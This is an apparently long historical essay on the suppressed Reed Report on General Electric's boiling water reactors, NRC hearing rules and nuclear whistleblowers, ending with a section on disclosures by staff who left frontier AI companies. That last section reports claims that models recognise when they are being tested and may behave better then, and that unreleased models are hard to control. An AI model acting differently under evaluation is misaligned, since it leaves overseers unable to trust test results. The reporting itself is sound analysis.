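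Knuth and Minners told Benard Rusche that they had found no new areas of safety concern. They believed the NRC itself had raised many of the issues while reviewing applications. In their memorandum, which General Electric attached to its 1978 court papers, they acknowledged that they had not tried to trace how each problem had reached the agency. The General Electric report mentioned breaches of quality assurance procedures without giving examples. A company representative told them that its licensing group had looked into the breaches and found them too minor to report, and Knuth and Minners did not pursue the matter.

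The NRC also kept no list of the safety items. This became embarrassing in December 1977, when Representative John Dingell asked the agency for one, including when it had learned of each item and what anyone had done about it. The NRC had to ask General Electric for the report or a list. The company sent its list of 27 items in March 1978, and in April it let NRC staff and one of Dingell's aides read the report in Washington. In November the staff told the commissioners that they did not substantively disagree with the company's account of each item's status.

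### The Black Fox intervenors ask for it

Public Service Company of Oklahoma and two electricity cooperatives wanted to build two General Electric reactors, called Black Fox. On 19 May 1978 the intervenors asked the licensing board to admit a contention that the applicant and the NRC staff had not properly assessed the unresolved safety problems discussed in the Reed Report.

Neither the intervenors nor most of the agency's lawyers had seen the report. In *The Reed Report*, a note to an NRC colleague, Davis (1978) asked whether the staff had a copy, relied on it for any licence or had formally classed it as proprietary (commercially confidential). Vassallo answered no to all three in *Reed Report*. But on 10 July the staff agreed with General Electric that the list of items was proprietary, and that the whole report would be too if the company submitted it.

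By then the board had rejected the contention. It ruled on 29 June that the request was inexcusably late, because Hubbard, now one of the intervenors' consultants, had spoken about the report in Congress in February 1976, and the intervenors had filed a copy of his testimony with the board that April. The board said they could have sought the report through discovery if they had asked before late July 1976.

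The intervenors asked for the report again in October, while cross-examining a General Electric witness about stress corrosion cracking, in which steel under tension slowly cracks in reactor water. This time they asked only for the parts related to contentions the board had already admitted. The board told the parties to negotiate a protective agreement and ordered the applicant to produce the material on the 27 items. The applicant replied that it had no copy and that the report belonged to General Electric.

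At a meeting in Tulsa on 15 October, General Electric offered to write a summary of each safety-related issue in the report and its current status. The board could compare the summary with the original in private. The intervenors refused to leave that comparison to the board.

Two days later the board largely agreed with them. It held that a summary would not allow full cross-examination, and that it should not judge a summary's accuracy without hearing from the intervenors. It also thought nuclear experts would be better than lawyers at inspecting the report. It therefore ordered General Electric or the applicant to show the entire report to the intervenors' counsel and their three experts (Minor, Hubbard and Bridenbaugh). The subpoena followed on 18 October.

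General Electric moved to quash the subpoena on 30 October. It fairly complained that the board had called a request inexcusably late in June, then granted an even later one in October, when the hearing was already under way. The motion for the subpoena had asked only for material relevant to existing contentions, but the subpoena covered everything. The company also argued that disclosure of its plans to competitors could not be undone, that the board might lack the power to punish a consultant who breached confidence, and that these consultants were former employees who opposed nuclear power.

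General Electric's argument that the intervenors did not need the report was weaker. The company said it was "simply inconceivable" that a three-year-old study of availability could help anybody cross-examine a witness on safety. But the study discussed cracks in the stainless steel pipes of several operating reactors and recommended more research on the materials and water chemistry. The intervenors had been questioning the company's witness about cracking when they asked for the report.

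### Who could read what

The board never ruled on the motion, because the parties settled. Under a protective order of 5 January 1979, General Electric gave the NRC its first copy. Several documents describe the terms, including a refusal that the NRC (1980) sent to a member of the public and the appeal ruling by Posner (1984) in *General Electric Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

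| Reader | Access under the agreement |
|---|---|
| The licensing board's members | The whole report and the ten subtask reports, in confidence |
| The intervenors' lawyers | Word-for-word extracts relating to their contentions and the board's questions; the whole report only to check that the extracts were faithful |
| The intervenors' technical consultants | The extracts |
| Representatives of the parties | The list of 27 items, in confidence |
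| Other NRC staff | No access to the board's copy |
| The public | Nothing |

The intervenors did better than they would have under the company's October offer, because they got the original words instead of a summary and their own lawyers could check the selection of extracts. But the engineers who had brought up the report in Congress could not read all of it. The board had said in October that experts were better suited to the inspection than lawyers, and a lawyer can easily confirm that an extract is accurate without noticing that a relevant page is missing.

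Only excerpts of the report entered the hearing record, but the board used the full text to frame questions that it put to witnesses in closed sessions. Nobody can say whether this affected the outcome, because the board never decided the case. The applicants announced on 16 February 1982 that they were cancelling the plant, according to Public Service Company of Oklahoma's *Motion for Termination of Proceeding and Withdrawal of Application*.

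### Eight years of requests under FOIA

Once the NRC held a copy, members of the public could request it under FOIA. A man in Tulsa did so on 13 February 1979, as an NRC letter to him confirms, so the NRC's 1987 history is wrong to date the first request to September. A Cincinnati lawyer asked on 7 March. The board refused both requests, and in June it told another Tulsa applicant that it had asked the commissioners whether to return the report to General Electric. By January 1980 it had turned down five requests. It also withheld the list, and the extracts that the intervenors had received.

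FOIA exempts confidential commercial information. Apart from trade secrets like secret formulas, the courts had limited this exemption to information whose release would cause its owner substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the agency to get similar information in future. On 9 October 1980 the four commissioners split evenly on whether release would make similar information harder to get, and they treated the tie as a reason to release the report. On competitive harm, they wrote only that the staff had no adequate basis for concluding that General Electric would suffer substantial harm.

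General Electric asked for its report back the next day, under an NRC rule that let companies withdraw a document after losing a claim of confidentiality. The commissioners refused. According to the NRC's reply to a later requester, the company sued on 17 October, and a federal court barred disclosure on 31 October while the case continued. The district judge eventually upheld the commissioners' decision, and General Electric appealed.

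In December 1984 Posner, writing for the appeals court, rejected most of the company's arguments. The court held that the report was an agency record, despite a protective order, because the NRC had demanded and received it for use in a formal case. The withdrawal rule did not apply once somebody had made a FOIA request, because otherwise every company could empty the public file at the end of a licensing case. Competitors would want to show customers General Electric's criticisms of its own reactor, but the court held that such embarrassment was not the competitive harm that the exemption covered.

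General Electric's evidence that disclosure would harm it was weak. Its main affidavit, two and a half pages long, said that the report would reveal the company's "game plan" to competitors but named none. A staff economist had told the NRC that General Electric faced little competition, and that if the company had ignored the report's recommendations for five years, this only confirmed it. In the company's favour, Westinghouse, its chief competitor, had orally requested the report.

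The court nevertheless sent the case back to the commissioners for an explanation. They had dealt with competitive harm in a single sentence and had not mentioned General Electric's affidavits, so the court could not tell what their reasons were. It remarked that the report was becoming "an historical curiosity" and that the company had perhaps already won by delay. In July 1986 the commissioners voted again and decided to keep the report secret.

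Parts of the Reed Report became public through a lawsuit between General Electric and the owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio. The two sides exchanged documents in discovery, and excerpts from the report reached a newspaper, which published some of their contents in 1987. Other newspapers stated or implied that the NRC had conspired with the company to hide the report. On 2 June the NRC set up a group to review it again. The next day a local group, Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy, sued for the report's release.

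The group finished in July. Its public evaluation went through all 25 items, although the report itself was still secret and the NRC had agreed nine years earlier that disclosing even the list could substantially harm General Electric.

### Whether the NRC already knew

The NRC concluded in 1976, 1978 and 1987 that the report contained no safety issue its staff did not already know about. The 1987 group added that nothing in the report justified restricting any General Electric reactor. These conclusions deserve some weight, particularly those from 1987, when specialists examined all ten subtask reports as well as the main one.

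Someone who distrusted the NRC could reply that the agency was judging its own earlier knowledge. Only the NRC could say what it had known, and outsiders could not compare its answer with the report. Posner made a related point when he wrote that the public may want to verify an agency's claim to have used only part of a document. Three of the 25 items allow a better test than either side's general statements.

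Bridenbaugh had warned Congress about containment loads, the forces from steam and water in the suppression pool. The task force wrote in mid-1975 that all three of the company's containment types were undergoing further analysis and that the Mark I and Mark II were "likely to be redesigned and retrofitted". The NRC was right that this was not new to it, because it was already pressing the Mark I owners about the loads. But when it assured the public in January 1976 that only the Vermont plant had the problem, anyone with the report could have answered that General Electric's own task force expected to alter the whole class of plants. The passage would have helped Bridenbaugh in February, when the committee had little more than the engineers' word against the agency's, although the task force was only predicting a redesign and did not admit that the plants were too dangerous to run.

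Steam bubbles in a boiling water reactor slow the chain reaction. If the turbine stops suddenly, the pressure rises, the bubbles collapse and power surges until the control rods go in. The group on nuclear systems found that General Electric's design figure for this surge in its newest model, the BWR-6, was too small by a factor of 4.3, and that the rods would be much less effective near the end of a fuel cycle. Plants might have to run as much as 20 per cent below full power.

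In the NRC's 1987 evaluation, the staff classed this as a matter of cost with no safety significance, much as General Electric's managers had in March 1976. That holds as long as the calculations are honest. The staff also noted that the cost of a shortfall creates "undue pressure" to offset it with optimistic and unverified methods, which could lead a plant to exceed its limits. Public safety therefore depended on how well the NRC checked the company's codes, which intervenors had been disputing since the emergency cooling hearings. General Electric later adopted faster control rods, new fuel and better-tested calculations, and the NRC approved them.

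**Quality assurance.** The report criticised the company for design reviews and audits that did not follow written procedures. The NRC said in 1987 that General Electric had since completed a programme that met its requirements. For its assurance about 1976, however, the NRC relied on what a company representative had told Knuth and Minners. The sceptic's case is much stronger here, because the two officials knew that there had been breaches but not what they were, so they could not judge independently whether the breaches mattered.

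The 1987 review also found six safety-significant issues that neither General Electric's 1978 list nor the NRC's review of it had highlighted. One was the cracking of stainless steel pipes, the subject closest to the cross-examination at Black Fox. The list mentioned stress corrosion only in the control rods of one old plant, Dresden 1. The extracts followed the intervenors' contentions, so they may have covered the pipes even though the list did not. Extensive cracking was discovered in the years after the report. The NRC expected cracked pipes to leak noticeably before they broke, but it did not consider this enough protection and required extra inspections.

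Another of the six was leakage through the valves that close the main steam pipes after an accident. Most plants had a limit of 11.5 cubic feet an hour for each valve, but tests at some plants had found leaks of up to 4,500. A 1986 NRC study used more realistic assumptions and concluded that radiation doses outside the plant would stay within the regulations even if a valve leaked about 1,500, a third of what the worst valves leaked. At Peach Bottom 3 in Pennsylvania the valves typically leaked over 3,000 cubic feet an hour, but after the plant adopted an industry group's maintenance recommendations, seven of the eight met the limit and the other only just missed it. The staff knew about these leaks independently of the report, but wrote in 1987 that the problem was still not fully resolved.

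The summary of the 1987 evaluation states without qualification that the report held no new safety issues, but the body mentions a possible exception. The group on electrical systems had advised General Electric to put one part of the company in charge of the power supplies for all its systems. In 1987 the NRC's staff were finding that utilities could not agree, and sometimes did not know, where the safety-grade part of the power supply to the reactor's protection system began and ended. They thought the company would have prevented this confusion by taking the advice, and they were considering whether to open a new generic issue.

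The NRC was probably right that it had heard of almost everything in the report, but the omissions weaken the claim that the 27 items were an adequate guide to the rest. In 1978 the agency asked General Electric for the safety issues in the study, but the company sent the results of a search for reportable defects. The agency raised no substantive objection, although its staff had the report in April of that year.

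The NRC continued to answer critics by citing its own reviews. In December 1989 it rejected a petition from the Ecology Center of Southern California to repair or close all General Electric reactors. *2.206 Regarding BWR Design Problems* (Butler, 1990) enclosed the decision, which relied on the 1976 and 1987 findings in discussing the report. The petition had described the report as mainly about the Mark II containment, but the NRC replied that, based on its own review of the text, the petitioner must have meant the Mark III.

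### Whether disclosure discourages self-criticism

General Electric's broadest argument was that forced disclosure would have a "chilling effect" on companies that examined their own failings. Glenn Sherwood, the company's licensing manager, said in an affidavit that such studies depend on participants speaking frankly. The company also drew an analogy to negligence cases, where a plaintiff cannot use repairs made after an accident as evidence of the defendant's fault, because people might otherwise avoid making repairs. The NRC's staff accepted the chilling-effect argument in July 1978, and the commissioners gave it as their reason for secrecy in 1986. They wanted to encourage similar studies and make sure that the NRC could see the results.

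Posner had already answered the second half of that reason. The NRC could subpoena any study it needed, as the licensing board had done with this one. It could also put pressure on a manufacturer that withheld safety information, because the manufacturer's customers needed NRC licences.

This is a good answer about access to existing reports, but a subpoena cannot produce a report that nobody wrote. General Electric worried that the next task force would soften its language, deliver its findings orally or never meet. Neither side offered evidence on how likely that was. The company would probably have kept commissioning such studies. It had strong commercial reasons to do so, since each point of reactor availability was worth money to its customers, and it said it had made similar studies of computers, aircraft engines and plastics. A loss of candour is more plausible, because an engineer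 who expects a hostile lawyer to read a sentence aloud will write it more carefully, and may leave out the forecast that a whole line of containments will need rebuilding.

Some of that loss may be worth accepting. Secrecy also does harm, because people who live near a reactor cannot act on a warning they never see. The Black Fox agreement was a sensible attempt to reduce both harms. It let the intervenors use the relevant passages to question witnesses while keeping those passages from Westinghouse. Its main flaw was the restriction on the consultants. General Electric had argued in its motion that the subpoena would have a chilling effect even with a protective order. That is harder to believe, because engineers write frankly in companies that are sued all the time, and the Zimmer lawsuit eventually exposed the report to a hostile party without any help from the NRC.

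The courts later moved towards the industry's position. *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, a 1992 appeal ruling summarised by ELR, concerned safety reports that an association of nuclear utilities had given to the NRC. The association had compiled them from candid comments by plant employees. The court held that FOIA protects any commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally make public. This might not have protected the Reed Report, since General Electric gave it up only after a subpoena. The rule gives companies a reason to share candid studies with the regulator before anyone compels them to, but the public still has to rely on the regulator's account of those studies.

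## Rules that admitted, excluded or protected insider evidence

In June 1978 the Black Fox board rejected the contention about the Reed Report because it came too late, without deciding whether the report mattered to safety. An insider's evidence had to pass several such procedural tests before it could affect a licence. Insiders also needed protection from their employers, which depended on separate rules.

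### Getting evidence before a board

A licensing board admitted evidence that was relevant, material, reliable and not repetitious. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Practice and Procedure Digest* (1984) says that, in applying this standard, boards let an intervenor present its own evidence only on issues it had raised itself. For example, an intervenor whose only contention was about evacuation could not present an engineer's proof of bad welds until it had amended its contentions. The digest summarizes decisions up to 1981, and its preface warns that it probably contains errors.

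Cross-examination was a little freer. Intervenors could question other parties' witnesses on any disputed issue in which they had a discernible interest, but could not raise new issues this way. In 1978 an appeal board, one of the panels that reviewed licensing boards' rulings, confirmed that intervenors could build a case through cross-examination without calling their own witnesses. A leaked document could therefore help intervenors even if the person who leaked it never testified.

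Boards accepted hearsay if it seemed reliable, but evidence from anonymous sources had more trouble meeting that test. In 1977 an appeal board excluded a statement that an unnamed expert had made to a witness with no expertise. In 1979 another gave no weight to affidavits that did not identify the people they quoted. These rulings were fair to the applicant, since nobody can cross-examine an unknown engineer. But they meant that papers like those Myron Cherry received in unmarked envelopes were mainly useful for questioning a witness who could identify them.

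### Late contentions and closed records

Insiders rarely resigned to suit the timetable of a licensing case. If an intervenor learned of a problem after the deadline for contentions, the board had to weigh five factors. They appear in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules of practice, as they stood before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) replaced them:

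1. whether the intervenor had good cause for being late
2. whether it could protect its interest in some other way
3. how far its participation would help to develop a sound record
4. whether an existing party would represent its interest
5. how far it would broaden the issues or delay the case

A sudden resignation could provide good cause, as long as the intervenor acted on it promptly. An engineer who was ready to testify would also help with the third factor. The fifth usually counted against the intervenor, because a serious new problem tends to broaden a case. (From 1989 every contention also needed supporting facts or expert opinion, with references to specific sources.)

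Reopening a record that the board had closed was even harder. Appeal boards worked out the tests for this in the 1970s, starting with the Vermont Yankee case in 1973. They asked whether the motion was timely, whether the issue was significant, and whether the new evidence might have led to a different result. Seriousness mattered most, so a board could hear a grave issue raised late and refuse a minor one raised on time. The Vermont Yankee ruling did not require an affidavit, and allowed an intervenor to rely on letters between the staff and the applicant.

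The NRC put these tests into its rules in 1986 and made them stricter. An intervenor now had to show that a materially different result was likely and attach affidavits from experts or people who knew the facts. Suppose a board closes its record in March, and in June a welding inspector resigns and tells an intervenor that a contractor falsified test records for pipe welds. The inspector can swear to the falsification but may not know whether the plant would need those pipes in an accident. If not, the intervenor must quickly find a second witness who does. If nobody has raised welding in the case before, the motion to reopen must also satisfy the five factors for late contentions.

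The 1973 decisions let an intervenor use discovery to support a motion to reopen, but only if it could show in detail that discovery would produce what it needed. This requirement again favoured people who already knew which document to ask for. Once the NRC had made its final decision on a plant, its boards could not reopen the case. When an appeal board received a motion to reopen the case of the Marble Hill plant in Indiana in 1979, it could only refer the matter to the NRC's director of reactor regulation.

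Boards had one power that did not depend on the parties. If a board learned from any source of a significant unresolved safety issue, it had to reopen the record on its own initiative. In principle an insider could start this process with a letter, but most boards would hear about such an issue only if the applicant or the staff told them.

### Calling a particular NRC employee

An intervenor who wanted to subpoena a vendor's engineer had to show, at most, that the testimony was generally relevant. The NRC's executive director, however, chose the agency staff's witnesses, and a board could order a named NRC employee to testify only in "exceptional circumstances". The rule's example was an employee with direct personal knowledge of an important fact that the chosen witnesses did not know.

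That example would cover an inspector who had seen a cracked pipe. It might not cover someone like G. Norman Lauben, who had much the same information as other members of the emergency cooling task force but disagreed about what it proved. In 1981 the board in the case about the Midland plant in Michigan considered whether the testimony was necessary for a proper decision, whether the information was available elsewhere, and whether speed was needed. An intervenor who didn't know what an employee would say could hardly show that the testimony was necessary.

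An intervenor who wanted to hear from a dissenter at the NRC usually depended on the dissenter's superiors to send that person to testify. An agency needs some control over its witnesses, or its inspectors would spend much of their time at hearings. Once a witness had appeared, though, the NRC had to make that person available again if the board saw a need for more testimony.

### James Creswell and the duty to tell the boards

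The staff and the applicant had a duty to inform a board of significant new information while a case was pending. How well this worked depended on who decided what was significant. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, James Creswell, a reactor inspector in the NRC's regional office in Illinois, disagreed with others at the agency about what was significant.

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and steam and water escaped into the containment. The valve was on the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that keeps the pressure in the reactor's cooling system steady. When such a valve sticks open, the reactor loses water and the pressure falls until the water elsewhere in the system boils. The steam pushes water up into the pressuriser, so its gauge may show a high level while the reactor is running short of water. An operator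 who trusts the gauge may think the reactor has enough.

Creswell was worried about how the pressuriser behaved. One warning was that if a plant running at full power lost the feedwater to its steam generators, the pressuriser might be left with no liquid water. Creswell thought the licensing boards should be told about the problems, but others at the NRC disagreed, and the agency did not notify the boards.

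On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island lost its feedwater, a relief valve stuck open, and part of the core melted. The NRC then began to reconsider its decision not to tell the boards. An NRC official said in a deposition that the Davis-Besse event had raised concerns among the staff, but that it took several weeks after the accident to notice how similar the two events were.

The agency treated Creswell's next questions, seven concerns arising from the accident, very differently. On 29 May, Moseley (1979), in *Questions of Potential Safety Concern*, asked the NRC's reactor specialists to evaluate them. Mattson (1979), in *Safety Concerns*, divided them among two task forces and the division responsible for operating reactors, and wanted answers by 15 June. The NRC could evidently deal with an inspector's doubts in a few weeks when its managers thought them urgent.

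Telling the boards might not have prevented the accident. A notice would have gone to boards and parties in pending cases, but not necessarily to the operators at Three Mile Island. Creswell's warning also matched the accident only in part, because he warned of an empty pressuriser, whereas its level rose in the accident. The most helpful information was probably in the files of Babcock & Wilcox, the vendor. Newspapers reported that the company's internal analyses of the Davis-Besse event might have prevented the accident, or made it much less serious, if they had reached plant operators in time. An NRC memorandum written later in 1979 addressed that question. Still, a notice would have given intervenors at similar plants a specific event to ask about and the name of an inspector.

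Vendors, too, had to report defects in American plants, even if they learned of them abroad, but they did not have to report foreign accidents as such. *Public Hearing* (1979), from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, includes testimony about an event in August 1974 at Beznau, a Westinghouse reactor in Switzerland. A relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell and the level in the pressuriser rose, but the operator recognised the problem and blocked off the valve. Westinghouse wrote a report that September. Joseph LaFleur, an NRC official responsible for international programmes, testified that the company first mentioned the event to the agency at the end of April 1979. He guessed that hearing of Beznau earlier would not have changed American reactors, because the NRC seldom required changes after a single incident that ended well.

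### Protecting informants' names

Creswell worked for the regulator and could sign a memorandum, but construction workers who reported bad work to the NRC often insisted that it keep their names secret. Intervenors wanted the names because without them they could not tell from a report whom to call as a witness.

The leading case concerned the South Texas plant. The licensing board ordered the staff to give the intervenors the names of confidential informants, under a protective order barring their release to the public. On 8 May 1981 an appeal board reversed the order as an abuse of discretion. It relied on the informer's privilege, which lets the government withhold the names of people who report violations of the law. A name must still be disclosed if it is essential to a fair decision, but the appeal board found that the intervenors had only speculated that the names might help them.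 It also feared that disclosure would discourage others from coming forward.

The second reason is persuasive, because the NRC could not inspect every weld and relied on workers to tell it where to look. The first reason put the intervenors in a difficult position, because they had to show what an informant could add to the case before they could find out who the informant was.

Even after the decision, the NRC could not promise informants complete secrecy. Within a week, Thompson's *Protection of Confidential Informants* (1981) sent the decision to the agency's five regional directors and pointed out that a dissenting opinion described the care inspectors should take in explaining to informants the limits of their anonymity. The commissioners refused to review the case. In *Commissioner Gilinsky's Views Regarding Refusal to Review ALAB-639*, Gilinsky (1981) objected that they had "again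 lost an opportunity" to guide the boards and the staff, and wanted a coherent policy that balanced informants' safety against the public's right to information.

Boards could also restrict who saw a document or attended the questioning of a witness, as the Black Fox board had done with the Reed Report. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Protective Order* (1980), the board for Allens Creek, another Texas plant, issued such an order after an intervenor asked for documents about quality inspectors' complaints. Under the 1986 rules on reopening, an intervenor relying on a confidential informant had to name that person to the board and ask for a protective order. The board could then judge whether the source was credible without telling the applicant who it was.

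Such arrangements are hard to maintain with only a few informants. At Comanche Peak in Texas, the staff argued in a filing that identifying the eight informants who did not mind being named would probably expose the two who did.

The staff's duty to inform boards could also conflict with its promises to informants and with its own investigations. In 1983 the board for the Byron plant in Illinois ordered the staff to give evidence in a public hearing about unfinished investigations of an electrical contractor. The staff appealed, but the appeal board dismissed the appeal because the staff had offered no facts to support it, according to an NRC paper on the case. In May 1985 the NRC proposed a rule to deal with the conflict and received nine comment letters objecting to the proposed procedures.

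The informer's privilege belonged to the government, so it did not protect people who went to intervenors. In 1978, in a case about General Electric's Vallecitos test reactor, a licensing board ruled that the company's opponents had to name the people who had helped them analyse the issues, even though only the opponents' lawyer knew who those people were. An applicant has a fair claim to know the basis of the case against it, but engineers who quietly advised intervenors ran a greater risk of being named than those who quietly advised the NRC.

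### Section 210 and Bechtel's secrecy form

Employers could often guess who had talked, so workers also needed protection from retaliation. At first the NRC relied on its general power to investigate. In 1978 it tried to investigate the dismissal of a worker who had reported construction problems at the Callaway plant in Missouri, but the electricity company and its contractor refused to cooperate. A licensing board held that their refusal justified suspending the construction permit until they cooperated. The ruling put strong pressure on employers, but it was meant to secure the NRC's access to information rather than the worker's job.

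In 1978, Congress added Section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act, prohibiting employers from discriminating against workers who gave the NRC information about possible violations. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, which could order the employer to reinstate the worker. In July 1982, the NRC published its own rule requiring companies to post notices telling employees about their protection. The agency could penalise companies that broke the rule.

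Many workers had also signed secrecy agreements. At the Midland plant, the contractor Bechtel used one called Form 3002. Employees promised never to disclose information about the plans, specifications, methods or operations of Bechtel or its clients, except as part of their job or with Bechtel's written permission. The clause made no exception for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group, questioned the form in September 1982 and again in March 1983. The NRC (1983) replied that it would be illegal for Bechtel to use the form to punish workers for informing the agency, and promised to find out how employees understood it.

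The NRC's inspectors then asked eleven Bechtel employees at Midland about the form. The employees said it was a standard form to protect secrets and patents, and that it did not prevent them from talking to the NRC. The inspectors found no evidence that Bechtel had ever dismissed anyone for violating it, and saw that the required notices were posted.

This is weak evidence that the form did not silence people. Eleven is a small number for a construction site, and employees who were afraid of Bechtel might not have admitted it to a government inspector. The inspectors also asked only about talking to the NRC, and a worker who felt free to do that might still have believed that the form prohibited talking to an intervenor, a journalist or a member of Congress.

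Earl Kent, a welding inspector whom Bechtel dismissed from Midland on 1 March 1982, told a House subcommittee in June 1983 about being bound by secrecy agreements with the company. A few days before the dismissal took effect, Bechtel wrote to remind Kent that the agreements still applied. Kent went to the NRC that month and, unhappy with its response, went to public interest groups in the autumn "despite my agreement with Bechtel". The NRC contacted Kent about the San Onofre plant in California, where Kent had also worked, only after newspapers published the allegations.

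Kent's technical claims are harder to assess. The NRC reported in December 1982 that it had substantiated none of the allegations about San Onofre. Kent called the report a "whitewash" and pointed out that the NRC's inspector had found four supports missing from a hydrogen pipe. Bechtel attributed Kent's dismissal partly to a failed oral examination, while Kent cited good performance reviews from two earlier plants.

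### Richard Parks at Three Mile Island

Richard Parks was a Bechtel engineer working on the cleanup of the damaged reactor. His case is a better test of the law because the Department of Labor and the NRC both found that the companies had treated him unlawfully. Unger's *Rick Parks* tells the story from the engineers' side, drawing heavily on their sworn statements.

The cleanup team wanted to use a crane inside the containment to remove the roughly 150-ton top of the reactor vessel. The accident had damaged the crane, and workers had repaired it with some parts that differed from the originals. Parks thought the team was skipping required tests and safety reviews, and said so in a memorandum in mid-February 1983. The next day a manager told him that senior managers were discussing his transfer. Bechtel took away one of his posts and then removed him from the crane project. On 23 March he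 filed an affidavit with the NRC and a formal complaint of harassment. Bechtel suspended him with pay the following day, saying it wanted to protect him from other employees.

The plant's operator, GPU Nuclear, acted against three of its own staff over the same months.

| Person | What the employer did | What the person obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Parks, engineer | Suspended him in March 1983, later moved him to a plant in the Mojave Desert and dismissed him six months later | A reinstatement order that Bechtel never carried out, and a private settlement in 1987 |
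| Laurence King, director of site operations | Suspended him in February 1983 and dismissed him in March, citing a conflict of interest | A private settlement in October 1984 |
| Edwin Gischel, plant engineering director | Pressed him to take a neuropsychological test after a stroke, and transferred him in July 1983 when he refused | No settlement that Unger mentions |
| Joyce Wenger, King's secretary | Dismissed her in March 1983 | $3,740 in back pay and another job at the company |

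By mid-May, less than two months after Parks complained, the Department of Labor had found in his favour and ordered Bechtel to give him back his job. But Bechtel appealed, and Parks, who had two children to support, ran short of money and accepted a transfer before the appeal was over. A reinstatement order that an employer can delay by appealing is worth much less to an engineer who can't afford to wait.

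The NRC was much slower. It issued a violation notice to GPU Nuclear in August 1985, 29 months after the suspension, and proposed a penalty of $64,000. The company settled for $40,000 in 1987. That was a trivial sum on a project costing more than a billion dollars, and because it was a civil penalty, none of it went to Parks. He spent two years looking for a permanent job as a nuclear engineer, concluded that the industry had blacklisted him, and went into the precision tool business. Section 210 offered little help with employers who simply did not hire someone. (The Department of Labor did find that the Waterford plant had dismissed a worker for testifying about Comanche Peak, as a 1982 filing in that case noted.)

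The NRC's Office of Investigations found that GPU Nuclear had dismissed King unjustly and had no good reason to insist on Gischel's test. But the NRC's staff, who did not dispute either man's account of events, saw no harassment in either case.

In September 1983 the Office of Investigations substantiated the engineers' allegations about procedures, calling them "illustrative rather than exhaustive", though Parks himself fared less well. When the team used the crane to lift the reactor head in 1984, one of the crane's two sets of brakes failed, but the other held. The NRC later cited the company for adding a device to the crane that interfered with the brakes. Unger suggests that the engineers may have averted a serious accident by drawing attention to the crane, which is possible but hard to establish.

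Parks said most of the other engineers had agreed with him but kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. Some workers preferred to take their concerns to lawyers and campaigners outside the NRC. By the summer of 1987, the Government Accountability Project had about 600 allegations about the South Texas plant. The NRC questioned Billie Garde, a lawyer for the project, under oath in July and August. According to an NRC note, Garde refused to hand over the allegations because they came from clients.

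## What departing frontier AI staff have disclosed

People who have left frontier AI developers have rarely been as specific as Richard Parks, who complained to the NRC about missing tests on one particular crane. Their disclosures are of four kinds: forecasts and judgments about how dangerous the technology is, accounts of how a company behaves, specific technical facts, and documents. Facts and documents are much more useful to outsiders than forecasts, but most people whose departures became well known offered a forecast, and hardly any released a document.

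### The warnings of 2024

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team meant to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also said the team had struggled to get computing power. That claim could in principle be checked against OpenAI's public promise to give the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Leike gave no figures.

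Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting at OpenAI, left at about the same time. In June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It said that AI companies held "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could and could not do, how well their protective measures worked, and how likely various kinds of harm were. An intervenor in a reactor case would have wanted much the same information from a vendor. The letter asked the companies to let their staff speak, but disclosed none of this information itself.

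William Saunders, another signatory who had left OpenAI, gave more specific testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September. He said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Robert Pollard had made the same kind of technical claim about Indian Point. Anyone with OpenAI's security records could have confirmed or refuted Saunders's claim, but those records were not public.

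Other staff left in the next two years, including Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with another general warning. His warning drew about a million views online, according to the software blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), while Leike's had reached six million.

### Coxon's resignation

The main statements of autumn 2026 reached far more people.

| Who and when | What they said | Kind | Evidence offered | Company's reply |
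|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, researcher who left Anthropic, 8 September | OpenAI and Anthropic are racing towards AI that improves itself, and their staff fear it could kill everyone | Judgment, with some account of conduct | About three years' work at the two companies | Anthropic cited its safeguards, and its chief executive later agreed with much of the warning. OpenAI declined to comment |
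| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, serving research leads at Anthropic, September | Coxon is right about what staff believe, and nobody can yet reliably control such systems | Judgment, and an account of the state of research | Their own positions in the research | None separate from the reply to Coxon |
| David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, 3 October | OpenAI's culture leaves too little room for care | Account of conduct | Twelve launches, and incidents already public | OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices |
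| More than two dozen unnamed sources, 24 November | The strongest unreleased models are very hard to control in internal tests | Technical claims and judgment | Agreement among the sources | OpenAI cited new safety requirements. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back |

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He announced his departure in seven posts on X, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but believed nobody else would build the technology responsibly and so felt obliged to build it first. He also said that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press and expressed their fear in private. The first post had 169 million views within five days.

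A day after resigning, Coxon told Mills (2026), in an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". So when he called the company irresponsible, he was objecting to its taking part in the race at all, not reporting a skipped test or a false statement. Both companies say they are racing, so outsiders hardly need an insider to confirm it.

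The one technical fact Coxon mentioned was that models recognise when they are being tested. He said "they will think about the fact that they're being tested". A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, which would make a good result weaker evidence of safety. Outside researchers can look for this effect in publicly available models, but not in the unreleased models Coxon had been working on.

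### Colleagues who agreed

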